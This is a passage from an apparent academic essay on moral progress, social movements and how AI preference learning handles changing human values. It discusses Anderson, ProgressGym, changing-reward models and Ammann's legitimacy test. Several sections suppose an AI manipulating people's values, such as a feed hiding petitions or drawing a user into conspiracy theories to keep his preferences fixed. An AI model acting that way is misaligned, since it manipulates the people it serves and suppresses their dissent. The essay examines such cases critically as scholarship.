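In the interview with Cushing, Anderson credits British abolitionists with inventing the modern social movement, including its local chapters, petitions and publicity campaigns. When Cushing remarks that the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights lobby, now uses the same methods, Anderson agrees that movements are not inherently progressive. She suggests asking whether a movement corrects the moral biases of the powerful.

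Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, object that this test assumes what it needs to prove. They compare it with a double-blind trial, which gives people confidence in a drug without assuming that the drug works. Anderson wants a moral procedure that gives people the same kind of confidence in its result. But her procedure counts every affected person's refusal as evidence because it assumes that all human beings have equal moral standing. A slaveholder who denied that equality would also deny that a runaway had shown anything about right and wrong. The procedure can therefore support abolition only because it starts from the belief in equality that abolition was meant to establish.

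They defend equal standing on practical grounds rather than concluding that it is arbitrary. They argue that norms that treat all people as equals help large numbers of strangers to cooperate, and work best when people believe in them for their own sake. Someone could accept this as a reason to keep the value while thinking that people created it.

In *Trust the Process* (2025), Sauer doubts that describing the process behind a change could be enough to show that the change was progress. He is replying to the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who defines progress as a way of learning from experience to solve problems, but much of his argument applies to Anderson too. The officials who planned the Holocaust at the Wannsee Conference used what they had learned to solve what they regarded as a problem. A country that opens marriage to gay couples may have learned nothing new about solving problems and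 may only have let more people use an existing solution. Sauer argues that people also have to judge the result in order to call one of these changes progress and the other an atrocity.

Anderson can answer the Wannsee case by pointing out that the victims had no voice there, but this answer again assumes that everyone's voice counts. Her theory seems most useful to people who already accept that assumption and want to know how they might still be wrong.

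### How far the cases reach

Anderson takes most of her evidence from the end of slavery, with shorter discussions of civil rights and gay rights, all campaigns that achieved a great deal. If contention by the excluded usually led to moral learning, slave rebellions throughout history should have produced it more often. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that slaves attacked slavery in many civilisations, but that no lasting moral campaign against it existed before Britain's in the eighteenth century. Contention was therefore not sufficient, and it may not be necessary either. Anderson insists that the oppressed themselves must take part, but animals and infants cannot organise, and many countries have laws against cruelty to them, which other people campaigned for.

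Tam argues that even the British campaign against the slave trade fits the theory badly. Most of its members were white Britons, and the enslaved people in the colonies could not take part on equal terms. Black abolitionists in Britain made important contributions but remained a small minority. Tam also says the British public did not need to learn that slavery was wrong, because most people already knew. Slavery's defenders in Britain seldom claimed that slaves were unfit for freedom and mainly appealed to the national economy.

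According to Tam, a social norm held the public back. Members of a group feel they owe it to one another to follow the group's norms, whatever they privately think of them. This differs from Kuran's preference falsification, in which people conform for the sake of their reputation. Tam's example is someone alone with a plastic bottle and no recycling bin nearby, who hesitates to throw it in the rubbish although nobody would know. Tam thinks the abolitionists succeeded by persuading Britons that national honour required them to end the slave trade.

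Tam offers this as a correction to Anderson, but it may be a better argument for the creation view than hers. Tam holds that a nation can choose to take pride in its prosperity or in its humanity, and that morality leaves that choice open. If Britons began to take pride in something new, they created a shared value while their private opinions of slavery hardly changed. Whether θ changed depends on whether it stands for each person's private opinions or for the public's commitments as a group. The assistance game has only one human, so it does not distinguish the two.

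New values may also have causes other than protest. Sauer lists several drivers of moral progress: material changes such as technology and the size of societies, the demands of coordinating large groups, new knowledge, social struggle and experiments in living. He stresses that they are hard to separate in practice. He cites research by Christian Welzel, who argues that people with more resources come to value freedom more, and then demand it together. If Welzel is right, growing prosperity could produce both the protest and the values, and protest would get credit for a change already under way.

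Sauer says that when movements do matter, they can work in two ways. Sometimes they reveal existing preferences, for instance by showing parents that most other families would also like to stop having their daughters' genitals cut. He says people who campaign against a norm can also create entirely new preferences, but he gives no rule for telling which has happened.

### Whether movements discover moral truths

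A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, slavery was wrong in ancient Rome, and the abolitionists discovered this rather than made it so. Anderson's talk of correcting bias fits this reading well, because a bias is usually a departure from some standard.

Brown's evidence that an enduring campaign began only once is a problem for realists. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, and one might expect people to discover an important moral truth independently too. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown explains the timing of the British campaign by the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath, which sounds more like an accident than a discovery. A realist can reply that powerful interests suppressed the idea everywhere else, and that the example of the first successful campaign spread so widely that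 later ones could not be independent. It is hard to tell from a single case which explanation is better.

Sauer also criticizes realism. Realists often argue that societies began with different values and gradually came to agree, and that moral facts best explain this. Sauer replies that studies find similar basic values in all cultures and periods, so there was never much disagreement. He thinks moral progress happens mainly in institutions, not in people's minds. This is a problem for the creation view too, since it leaves fewer new values for protest to create. However, people can agree about fairness or loyalty in general while disagreeing about whether slaves are owed any, and an AI would need to resolve that disagreement.

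A movement that discovers a moral truth can also create a new public value. People came to believe that the Earth moves round the Sun at some point in history, though it had always done so. Similarly, slavery could always have been wrong, and a movement could still have created a public that cared about ending it. Moral realism therefore doesn't imply that θ, which stands for what people want, stayed fixed. Designers who wanted a machine to follow the moral truth regardless of what people wanted would have to give it a different goal.

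### Whether people join with their values already formed

If protest creates values, it should at least change the people who take part. Moody-Adams argues that it does, and that through movements, people who had seen themselves as powerless have gained confidence and a sense of why they ought to act. But people choose to join protests, and they may do so because they already hold those values.

Suppose some of a town's residents join a campaign, and a survey afterwards finds that they rate its cause at 8 out of 10 on average, while everyone else rates it at 4. If the same people had rated it at 7 before they joined, and everyone else at 4, then three points of the four-point gap were already there, and taking part did not double their support. A survey of the crowd on the day of a march cannot show how much of their support existed before they joined and how much developed afterwards.

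People also join for reasons that have little to do with values. In a lecture at the LSE (2012), a social scientist recalled belonging to the radical student group SDS at the end of the 1960s. It troubled his conscience that deep political commitment was only part of the reason he went to protests. He thinks scholars pay too little attention to how much fun movements can be. Someone who comes for the company may pick up the values later, which would support the creation view, or may never pick them up.

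In 1964, hundreds of mostly white students went to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. In *Freedom Summer* (1988), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared them with applicants who were accepted but did not go. The two groups had expressed similar values in their applications, but those who went had more experience of activism and more friends who were going. Some twenty years later, they were also more politically active and further to the left than those who had stayed home. It seems that their values led them to apply, their friends helped get them there, and the summer then changed them further, although their earlier activism may explain some of the difference. An AI that had learned the volunteers' values from their application forms would have missed any change the summer caused.

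## The view that preference learning can let values change

An AI can keep observing people and still miss a change in their values if it assumes that θ is fixed. Suppose it has 1,000 observations of people accepting an institution. Then everyone changes their mind, and the next 200 observations are all rejections. If the AI treats all 1,200 as evidence about one fixed quantity, it will estimate that 200/1,200, or about 17%, of people reject the institution. It would need another 800 rejections in a row before its estimate reached a half.

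On the third view of protest, this is a problem only with the assumption that θ is fixed, and preference learning can work without that assumption. Designers can let θ change, but they then have to decide what changes it and whether the AI should treat some changes as better than others.

### Giving old evidence less weight

The simplest fix is for the AI to give older observations less weight. If each observation counts 1% less than the one after it, the same 1,200 observations give an estimate of 87%.

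*ATLAS* (2026) proves a related result about training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In this kind of training, developers keep the model close to a reference copy of itself. If preferences drift and the reference never changes, the model's loss can stay about the same every round. If developers regularly replace the reference, the average loss can fall towards zero. The proof assumes a short list of possible answers and a very simple form of preference, so it supports the general idea but provides little evidence of how well any real system would do.

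Forgetting also makes an AI easier to mislead. Suppose the public still accepts the institution, but a scandal produces 50 rejections in a row. The AI with a fixed θ raises its estimate from zero to about 5%, while the one that forgets raises it to about 40%. The faster an AI forgets, the more likely it is to mistake a passing mood for a change in values.

People's moral judgements vary a lot over short periods. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks and judged 60 pairs per session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Models trained on these choices had error rates 5–16% higher for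 the least stable participants than for the most stable ones.

Some participants seemed to adopt a simpler rule as they went on, while others varied more or less at random. Someone who starts by weighing eight facts about each patient and ends up using two may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired. Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow changes that come from working out what matters and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they find that methods based only on choices are poor at identifying how and why people changed.

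Another option is to keep θ fixed and assume that the person is still learning what she likes, as Chan and colleagues did with their slot machines. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's behaviour. If the observer assumes only that her average loss shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for her by guessing whichever one she chose last. But it cannot always learn how much better that option is than the others, since the choices of someone who has settled on the best option reveal little about how much worse the rest are. If she still chooses worse options occasionally, and chooses them less often the worse she thinks they are, the observer can infer the size of the differences from how often she chooses each option.

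An observer that predicts people will repeat their last choice would switch from acceptance to rejection after a single observation, whether people had discovered an old preference or formed a new one. An AI that only has to follow the public may therefore not need to determine which happened. But this observer would be as easy to mislead as the forgetful AI, and it would have no estimate of how much the public was willing to give up for abolition. The method based on frequencies averages over the whole record, so it again gives the estimate of 17%. It works in the long run only because a learner's early mistakes eventually become a small share of her choices.

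### Following a θ that changes on its own

In their online version of the assistance game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ vary between rounds, and both players find out the reward after each round.

Suppose a woman wants tea on some days and coffee on others, and can press a red or a blue button to tell her assistant which she wants. The assistant has to learn what the buttons mean while she learns to use them consistently, but it does not have to predict what she will want. The paper therefore compares the pair with the best fixed code, meaning the rules for her and the assistant that together would have earned the most over all the rounds.

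The paper gives practical methods by which the two can learn separately and, in the long run, earn an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best code would have earned. After 10,000 rounds, they could still be about 0.1 per round below that level, out of a maximum reward of 1, ignoring constants that may be large. If they agree beforehand on how sequences of button presses will stand for rules, the shortfall drops to about 0.01. No efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction than 63% unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

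An assistant like this could follow a public that turned against slavery, if it understood how the public expressed its wishes. It would also follow a public that turned back in favour of slavery, because each round's θ sets the reward for that round and no θ ranks above another. It has an advantage over a real AI because it learns the exact reward after every round. Nobody could tell a real AI each day how well its handling of a campaign had served the public.

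The guarantee also depends on nature fixing the sequence of θ before play. The paper shows why with a guessing game. There are three possible preferences, but the human has only two signals, and the pair scores a point whenever the assistant names the right preference. Over 600 rounds, at least one preference must come up at most 200 times, so a code that used the two signals for the other two preferences would have scored at least 400 points.

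Now suppose nature can study all the earlier rounds before it picks the next preference. The human and the assistant can try to be unpredictable by changing their rules at random, but they choose separately and so cannot match their changes. Whatever they do, there is always some preference that they will get right no more than half the time, and nature picks that one. They can expect at most 300 points, at least 100 fewer than the best code, and this gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds. (Since 63% of 400 is only about 253, the proof does not rule out the weaker guarantee in this small game. With five preferences and four signals, it does.)

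A public is not an adversary of this kind, but if people's values respond to what an AI does, its designers need some account of how. The online assistance game does not include one.

### Letting the AI affect θ

The changing-reward model, or DR-MDP, of Carroll and colleagues does include one. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that its actions affect. It has five parts:

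- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible values of θ;
- A, the actions that the AI can take;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the next state is s′ and the next reward parameter is θ′, given the current state s, the current θ and the AI's action a;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for each step as θ would score it, with one such function for every θ in Θ.

T is the important part because the world and the person's values change together, and the AI's action can affect both. Suppose an AI runs a news feed while a petition to abolish an institution is circulating. The public's θ starts as "keep". Each month, it switches permanently to "abolish" with probability 0.05 if the AI does nothing, 0.1 if the AI promotes the petition and 0.02 if the AI hides it. After a year, the chance that the public wants abolition is 46% if the AI has done nothing (the no-action baseline), 72%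 if it has promoted the petition every month and 22% if it has hidden the petition every month.

The model, however, gives dissenters no aims or choices of their own, since the only action in T is the AI's. The people who wrote the petition, those who signed it despite the risk and the organisers who chose the moment are represented only by the number 0.05. Campaigners who found that an AI was hiding their petition might march instead, but the model would reflect this only if its designer had foreseen it and raised the 0.02.

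Protest also stops being evidence in the changing-reward model, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know everyone's possible reward functions and how they change. They make this assumption to show that hard problems remain even then. As a result, a petition can change θ in their model, but the AI has nothing to learn from it. A basic assistance game lets the AI learn about θ from a petition but keeps θ fixed. Real petitions can both reveal and change what people value, so to represent them properly, a model would need a hidden θ that can change and citizens whose actions both reveal and change it.

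Carroll and colleagues designed the model for one person, but they remark that θ could instead represent the combined preferences of a group, so that the model could describe changes in a society's values. However, a group's combined preferences can change even when no individual's do, which matters for suffrage. Suppose that 30 of 100 voters reject an institution. That share could rise to 60% because another 30 voters changed their minds, or because 75 people who had always rejected the institution won the vote, making the total 105 out of 175. A θ that records only the percentage would change by the same amount in both cases. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations instead, including how people's differences and social ties affect the result, and finds patterns that are hard to predict from models of one person.

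### Why the model cannot choose between values

The changing-reward model also does not distinguish improvements from other changes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He does not want to see them, but once he has seen some, he wants more. Most people would say that the AI should not show them to him. If the AI were introducing him to opera instead, the same probabilities and rewards might describe a good education, so the reason for treating the two cases differently must come from outside the model.

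Designers therefore have to add an objective that specifies which θ to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find serious faults in all of them. *Constructive Alignment* likewise concludes that modelling change doesn't fully determine the AI's goal, because somebody still has to decide which of people's evolving preferences should count. Designers face the same decision if they treat θ as part of the state and write a single fixed reward function over θ and the rest of the state.

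A bad choice can do more harm than the slow estimate of 17%. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, and the AI keeps using that first θ. Its best policy is to keep him as he is, and to draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues point out that learning his preferences again later may not help, because he will say he is happy with things as they are. Similarly, if a news feed hides every petition, its owners may survey the public each year and correctly find little demand for change, partly because the feed's AI has stopped the public's values from changing.

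### Learning from nine centuries of text

*ProgressGym*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is based on the idea that an AI might learn from history which way values tend to develop. They worry that AI systems trained on present-day opinion will reinforce it, which could produce value lock-in. They want AI to imitate moral progress instead, and built a set of tests for methods meant to do this.

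They collected 38 gigabytes of text from between 1221 and 2022, mostly books and legal documents. For each of nine centuries, they trained two language models of different sizes on that century's texts, 18 in all. Each model stands in for the people of its time. To measure a model's values, they asked it thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and its view of the world, and reduced the answers to 19 numbers. They scored the similarity of two models by how closely their lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, with 1 for an exact match in direction.

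In each test, an AI passes through the centuries in order and learns from the answers of the stand-ins. The best results were:

| Test | What earns a high score | Full marks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | The AI's values are close to those of the current century | 8 | 7.03 |
| Predict | The AI's values are close to those of later centuries | 45 | 31.68 |
| Coevolve | The simulated people's values, after talking with the AI, are close to those of later centuries | 45 | 38.96 |

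In the first two tests, θ changes in a fixed way, because the next century's stand-in replaces the current one whatever the AI does. In the third, the researchers train the simulated people partly on the next century's answers and partly on the AI's, so history and the AI both affect θ. Protesters have no separate role in any of the tests. The model of the eighteenth century was trained on texts by both abolitionists and planters who published in the same decade, but most enslaved people left no texts to include.

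Qiu and colleagues compared retraining an AI on the current century's values with training it on a forecast that extends the trend. Simple retraining did best on the Follow and Predict tests. On Coevolve, fitting a curve to past values and forecasting two centuries ahead did best, but it beat simple retraining by only 0.3 points. Extending the trend in a straight line never did best. In two of the Coevolve runs, training on forecasts left the AI unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

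The forecasts would struggle with abolition because they use only the side each century's stand-in took. For each question, the record contains +1 if the stand-in preferred one answer and −1 if it preferred the other. Suppose −1 means accepting slavery. If the last two centuries gave −1 and then +1, the straight-line forecast is +3, a stronger rejection. If both gave −1, the forecast is −1 again, and it stays there until some century's stand-in changes sides. The record omits the minority who already opposed slavery, so the AI cannot predict the first reversal and can only project a stronger version of one that has already happened.

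It also cannot forecast answers to questions nobody has asked. No trend in the answers before 1975 would have led to the concept of sexual harassment. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say new concepts seem to be one of the main forces behind moral progress. They suggest AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy, which would be a different project from extending trends.

The stand-ins are also weak. Qiu and colleagues report that they reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and that their answers on basic moral questions hardly differ between centuries. The stand-ins started as modern language models, and another modern model had cleaned the old texts and translated them into present-day English. When the researchers asked the larger thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it answered in part that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king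 to be appointed by God, wording a medieval subject would hardly have used. The benchmark runs used only the smaller models. If the stand-ins for different centuries are this similar, an AI that never updated might also have scored well on Follow, but Qiu and colleagues compare only methods that update every century.

### Whether later means better

Predict and Coevolve both use a score that Qiu and colleagues call a measure of progress. For each century, it takes the AI's closest match in that century or any later one, then adds up the results. (In Coevolve, the simulated people take the AI's place.) With three centuries, an AI that matches the last one perfectly and the others at 0.5 gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An AI that matches the first one perfectly and the others at 0.5 gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Reversing the order of the centuries would swap the two AIs' scores.

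Qiu and colleagues call their approach "strictly value-neutral" because they make no assumption about which direction progress takes. They do not list the values an AI should move towards, but they do assume that later values are better, so their score cannot record a decline. Suppose someone had built the same test in 1780. The Atlantic slave trade had grown enormously over the previous three centuries, and an AI would have scored highest by sharing the values of the eighteenth century, when the trade was busiest.

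A defender could answer that the record as a whole supports the assumption, since slavery ended and women gained the vote in the later centuries. These may well have been improvements, but people today judge them with roughly the values of the last century in the series, and they might have approved of wherever the series ended. Someone with independent reasons to think abolition was right does not need the dates and could score an AI on those reasons directly.

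The assumption matters most in Coevolve, because there the AI influences people as well as learning from them. An AI that trains on a forecast and then talks to people will tend to push them towards it, so even a forecast that would otherwise have been wrong may come true. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a similar loop, in which language models learn people's beliefs and feed them back, and a population can settle on a false belief as a result. It also reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models, which fit the hypothesis but could have other causes. The paper can call the belief a population settles on a mistake because it deals with beliefs that are true or false. To call a change in values a mistake, designers would need a standard other than which values came later.

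## The view that an AI should judge how values change

On the fourth view, an AI that affects people's values also has to judge whether the changes are good, and how old or new a value is doesn't show how good it is. Some researchers would have AI systems follow norms that people have agreed on, rather than try to satisfy preferences. Others would judge a change by how it came about. Both groups hope to tell good changes from bad ones without first deciding which values are correct.

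### Norms that the people affected negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI because people construct them from their values, norms and reasons. A preference is therefore evidence about those things but has no authority of its own. They cite work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to what is available. A woman whose husband has always controlled the money may say she does not want any of her own, and an AI that satisfied this preference would help keep her dependent.

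Suppose a woman has adapted her preferences to a marriage that limits her freedom. If more information would change her mind, designers could treat what she says as a mistake about her fixed hidden preferences, θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that solution for such cases. But she may have adapted so thoroughly that no further fact would change her mind. An AI that only compares preferences then has no reason to favour the ones she would have formed in a freer marriage over the ones she has.

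They would instead give each AI system norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should behave as a good human assistant would. It should admit when it is unsure what the person wants, leave hard choices to her, and let her values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It should also refuse to harm other people for her. When Alice orders the burger that she once asked her assistant to refuse, the assistant could remind her of what she said and why, and let her decide, without having to work out which request reflects what she really wants.

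Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate its norms, and that the result should be something none of them can reasonably reject, a test developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. This test can give a different answer from adding up preferences. If 99 people each gain 1 unit from a practice and one person loses 50, the practice has a net gain of 49, but the one person may have good grounds to refuse it. In the paper's example of an AI that writes copyrighted stories, most users might enjoy it, yet the copyright holders could have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that developers might give more weight to the people most directly affected by a harm, who tend to know more about it.

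Negotiators can reach a deal without agreeing on how good every possible outcome is. For example, neighbours with different religions can agree on when to stop making noise. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues for fair deliberation as a way to stop one party from imposing its view on the rest. Since an AI can seldom wait for everyone to deliberate, the paper proposes that it use approximations that require fewer resources. An obvious approximation is to follow the existing norm, which works well until a movement challenges it.

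### People who had no part in the agreement

Movements often overturn norms that the excluded had no part in negotiating. An AI that followed the agreed norms of a slaveholding colony would have enforced property law written by slave owners. Charles Mills and Carole Pateman go further and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpret the social contract as a set of historical agreements to establish and maintain white supremacy and patriarchy. If they are right, exclusion was the purpose of the agreements, and adding a few people to the negotiations would not have fixed them.

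Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they would also let an AI follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and people excluded from the real negotiation can take part in a hypothetical one. How much this helps depends on where the bargaining starts. Suppose that under slavery an owner gets 10 units of well-being and an enslaved worker gets 1, and that under free labour the owner would get 6 and the worker 5. If they bargain from the present arrangement, the owner refuses free labour because he would lose 4. But if they start with neither having power over the other and each getting 3, both gain from free labour, and the worker would never accept slavery.

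The fair starting point gives the right answer, but whoever chooses it has already decided that one person may not own another. This assumption of equality is a good one, but negotiation did not produce it. Scanlon's version makes the same assumption. It condemns slavery because the worker's objection to being a slave is far stronger than the owner's objection to losing income, but only if the owner owes the worker a justification. Blunden and Lane found the same assumption in Anderson's theory.

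The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gauthier's answer is that the imagined contract binds no one and is a thought experiment about what rationality requires. With an AI, the system or its designers must carry out the thought experiment for people who are absent. Powerful people have done this badly before. Condorcet believed in equal rights but still imagined freed slaves as a vengeful mob. Before 1975, a designer imagining what women at work would object to might have left out sexual harassment, which did not yet have a name.

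Hypothetical agreement cannot fully replace actual agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for institutions through which people could actually take part, and they want AI systems to keep adapting as norms evolve. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AI systems in general. Instead of asking what humans want, they would ask which arrangements can last when everyone adapts to everyone else, and which processes select the good ones. They argue that an arrangement loses legitimacy when the people it affects have no meaningful control over it, and that those people then resist it, get around it or withdraw.

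On this account, a protest is a sign that an agreement needs reopening, and an AI should respond by keeping negotiation possible. That seems right, but the absence of protest is little proof that an agreement is legitimate. Slavery lasted for centuries in many societies although slaves resisted it, so an arrangement can last without being legitimate.

### Changes that people direct themselves

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, focuses on how people's values change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI is increasingly able to cause both kinds. On her view, an AI should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

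Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure. A government can win a fair election and then pass bad laws. Similarly, her test concerns how a change in values came about, not whether the new values are good.

Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. One, Daniel, falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he enjoys it. Another, Elsa, joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann's test is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meeting, but the cult then weakened her ability to choose.

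The third person, Finley, had no interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm started showing videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the algorithm largely to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann considers this change only partly legitimate.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, applies a similar distinction to conversations. It does not count a change as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. It also excludes cases where the AI corrects a factual mistake and the user's values adjust naturally. But people who have been successfully manipulated also feel that their values are their own, and Elsa, for example, would probably say that she loves jazz.

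Protest is an awkward case for this test. Someone who goes to a meeting out of curiosity, argues with the speakers and joins a year later resembles Daniel. But Anderson's account of bias implies that powerful people often listen only when a boycott or a strike forces them to, and a merchant under boycott did not choose to reconsider segregation. One way to keep the test is to distinguish forcing someone to pay attention from forcing someone to agree. The boycott threatens the merchant's business, but he can still hear the case against segregation and reject it, whereas Elsa's cult attacked her ability to reject anything.

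Upbringing is harder to fit into Ammann's account, because nobody directs the process by which they get their first values, and a child cannot slow or stop most of it. Ammann describes the account as provisional and says that parenting and education would be good areas in which to examine it. Her test of legitimacy can also forbid a change that nearly everyone would welcome, such as making everybody peaceful instantly at the press of a button. She would accept that result, because she thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

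### Preventing change as a harm

Ammann argues that if people have a right to shape their own lives, a society that keeps them from exploring new values violates that right. This claim about prevention matters most for an AI with a fixed θ, because such an AI can do harm without manipulating anyone. Extending John Stuart Mill's argument for free speech, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should act on their best present understanding while protecting their ability to revise it.

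She explains how the harm could happen without anyone intending it, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". It works in steps:

1. What people value guides what they notice.
2. When they express a value as a metric, such as a student's grade average, they notice what the metric measures and pay less attention to the rest, such as curiosity.
3. Since they no longer notice what the metric leaves out, they have fewer chances to discover that it is incomplete.
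4. The metric comes to dominate their decisions.

An AI can make this worse because it applies the metric more consistently than a person would. A human recruiter who reads an odd application may realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong kind of candidate. An AI that screens applications by the existing criteria rejects that candidate before any human reads the application. An AI that runs a news feed for a public with θ at "keep" may hide petitions because few people have shown interest in them.

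Ammann does not think that writing values down always has this effect, and she accepts that AI could help people develop their values. But her argument weakens the idea that an AI can stay neutral by serving present preferences. If an assistant fills someone's day with things she already likes, she misses the chance encounter that would have changed her mind.

### Limits on how far an AI may shift preferences

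In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran turn concerns like these into constraints on an AI that tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate. The AI must not set her short-term wants against her deeper values or make her factual beliefs less accurate. At the end of the period, she should be able to look back and endorse how things went. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

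A further constraint limits the AI's influence. It compares what the person would want under the AI's policy π with what she would want under a baseline policy π₀, which is often the no-action baseline. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]),

where E means the expected value. The AI must keep Δ(t) at or below a cap δ at every step, and it must keep the sum of all the gaps at or below a budget B. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change. As they write it, however, it limits the size of the gap at any moment, so an AI could open the whole permitted gap on the first day.

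The news feed example in the previous section shows how the caps would work. After a year, the chance that the public wanted abolition was 46% if the AI did nothing, 72% if it promoted the petition every month and 22% if it hid the petition every month. The final gap is therefore 0.26 for promotion and 0.24 for hiding, so a cap of 0.25 would let the AI hide the petition all year but not promote it all year. The monthly gaps add up to about 2.3 for promotion and 1.8 for hiding, so a budget of 2 would have the same effect.

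These caps were arbitrary, and lower ones would rule out both policies. But no cap can express the view that hiding a petition is worse than promoting it, because the distance d has no direction. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If the designers had chosen promotion as the baseline, doing nothing would have produced the gap of 0.26 and hiding a gap of about 0.5.

Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on context. For an AI tutor, it might be what a student would come to want with a human tutor. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence, and that an AI may have to intervene in those cases. This concession is large because it covers any society that needs an abolition movement. The caps make sense as protection against a manipulative AI, but they also protect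 whatever values would have developed without it.

### Two identical cases with opposite verdicts

Two examples from Carroll and colleagues show why it is hard to write a general rule for good influence. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She does not want the nudge, but if she exercises, she feels energetic and wants the AI to nudge her in future, even when she is too tired to want it.

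Carroll and colleagues give the two cases exactly the same rewards:

| State of the person | AI does nothing | AI influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before conspiracy theories, or Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, or Diana when energetic | −100 | 100 |

If the person's state at the time determines each reward, constant influence over three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so the AI should influence both Diana and Bob. If the original preferences determine every reward, it should leave both alone. Many people think the AI should influence Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only these numbers can give that result.

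Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the two cases deserve opposite verdicts. They point out that nudging Diana may be paternalistic and that she may be right to want some peace. Someone who agrees with her can judge both cases the same way and avoid the puzzle. But the puzzle would return with any example of welcome influence that had the same structure, such as a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to enjoy reading.

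A better response is to describe the cases in more detail. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, so Kanwal and Tran's constraint on factual accuracy would protect him while still allowing Diana's trainer to act. Ammann's test could also distinguish the cases. Diana is directing the change if she installed the trainer herself, knew what it would do and can switch it off, but Bob is not directing his if the AI simply started showing him the videos.

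Carroll and colleagues agree that the problem arises partly because the model is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system as open-ended as a social media feed. Moral change adds another difficulty, because Kanwal and Tran apply their accuracy constraint to factual errors but not to moral disagreement. The constraint could stop an AI from claiming that slaves were happy, but it could not settle whether the AI should help someone who knew all the facts about slavery and still did not care.

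### Why choices do not show the reason for a change

To apply any of these tests, an AI would need to know how a person came to change. The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues suggests that a record of choices is not enough. The 404 participants they analysed changed, on average, 6–20% of their answers when shown the same pairs of patients again.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to facts such as years on the waiting list or number of dependent children. They then sorted the participants by how steady their answers and models were. In the steadiest group, 147 people relied more and more on the facts they considered most important. In the least steady group, 153 people kept using many facts and changing the weight they gave to each.

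People in the steadiest group may have worked out what mattered, or they may have grown tired. The least steady group is just as hard to interpret, because its members may have answered carelessly or treated each patient as a separate and difficult case.

Trusting slower answers because they seem more thoughtful would not solve the problem, since people who took longer tended to be slightly less consistent. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, which should help, although people can invent reasons afterwards. The study covered only two weeks and imaginary patients. A campaign that lasts for decades would leave much richer evidence, including speeches, letters and arguments with opponents, but it would also give an AI many more possible causes to separate.

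### Three tests of progress, tried on eugenics

If an AI did have a good record of how a change came about, it could apply three tests that the proposals above suggest: whether people endorse the change later, whether those affected took part, and whether the new view survives open criticism. It would be useful to try these tests on a movement that people now condemn, because approving successful reforms does little to show that a test can also reject bad changes.

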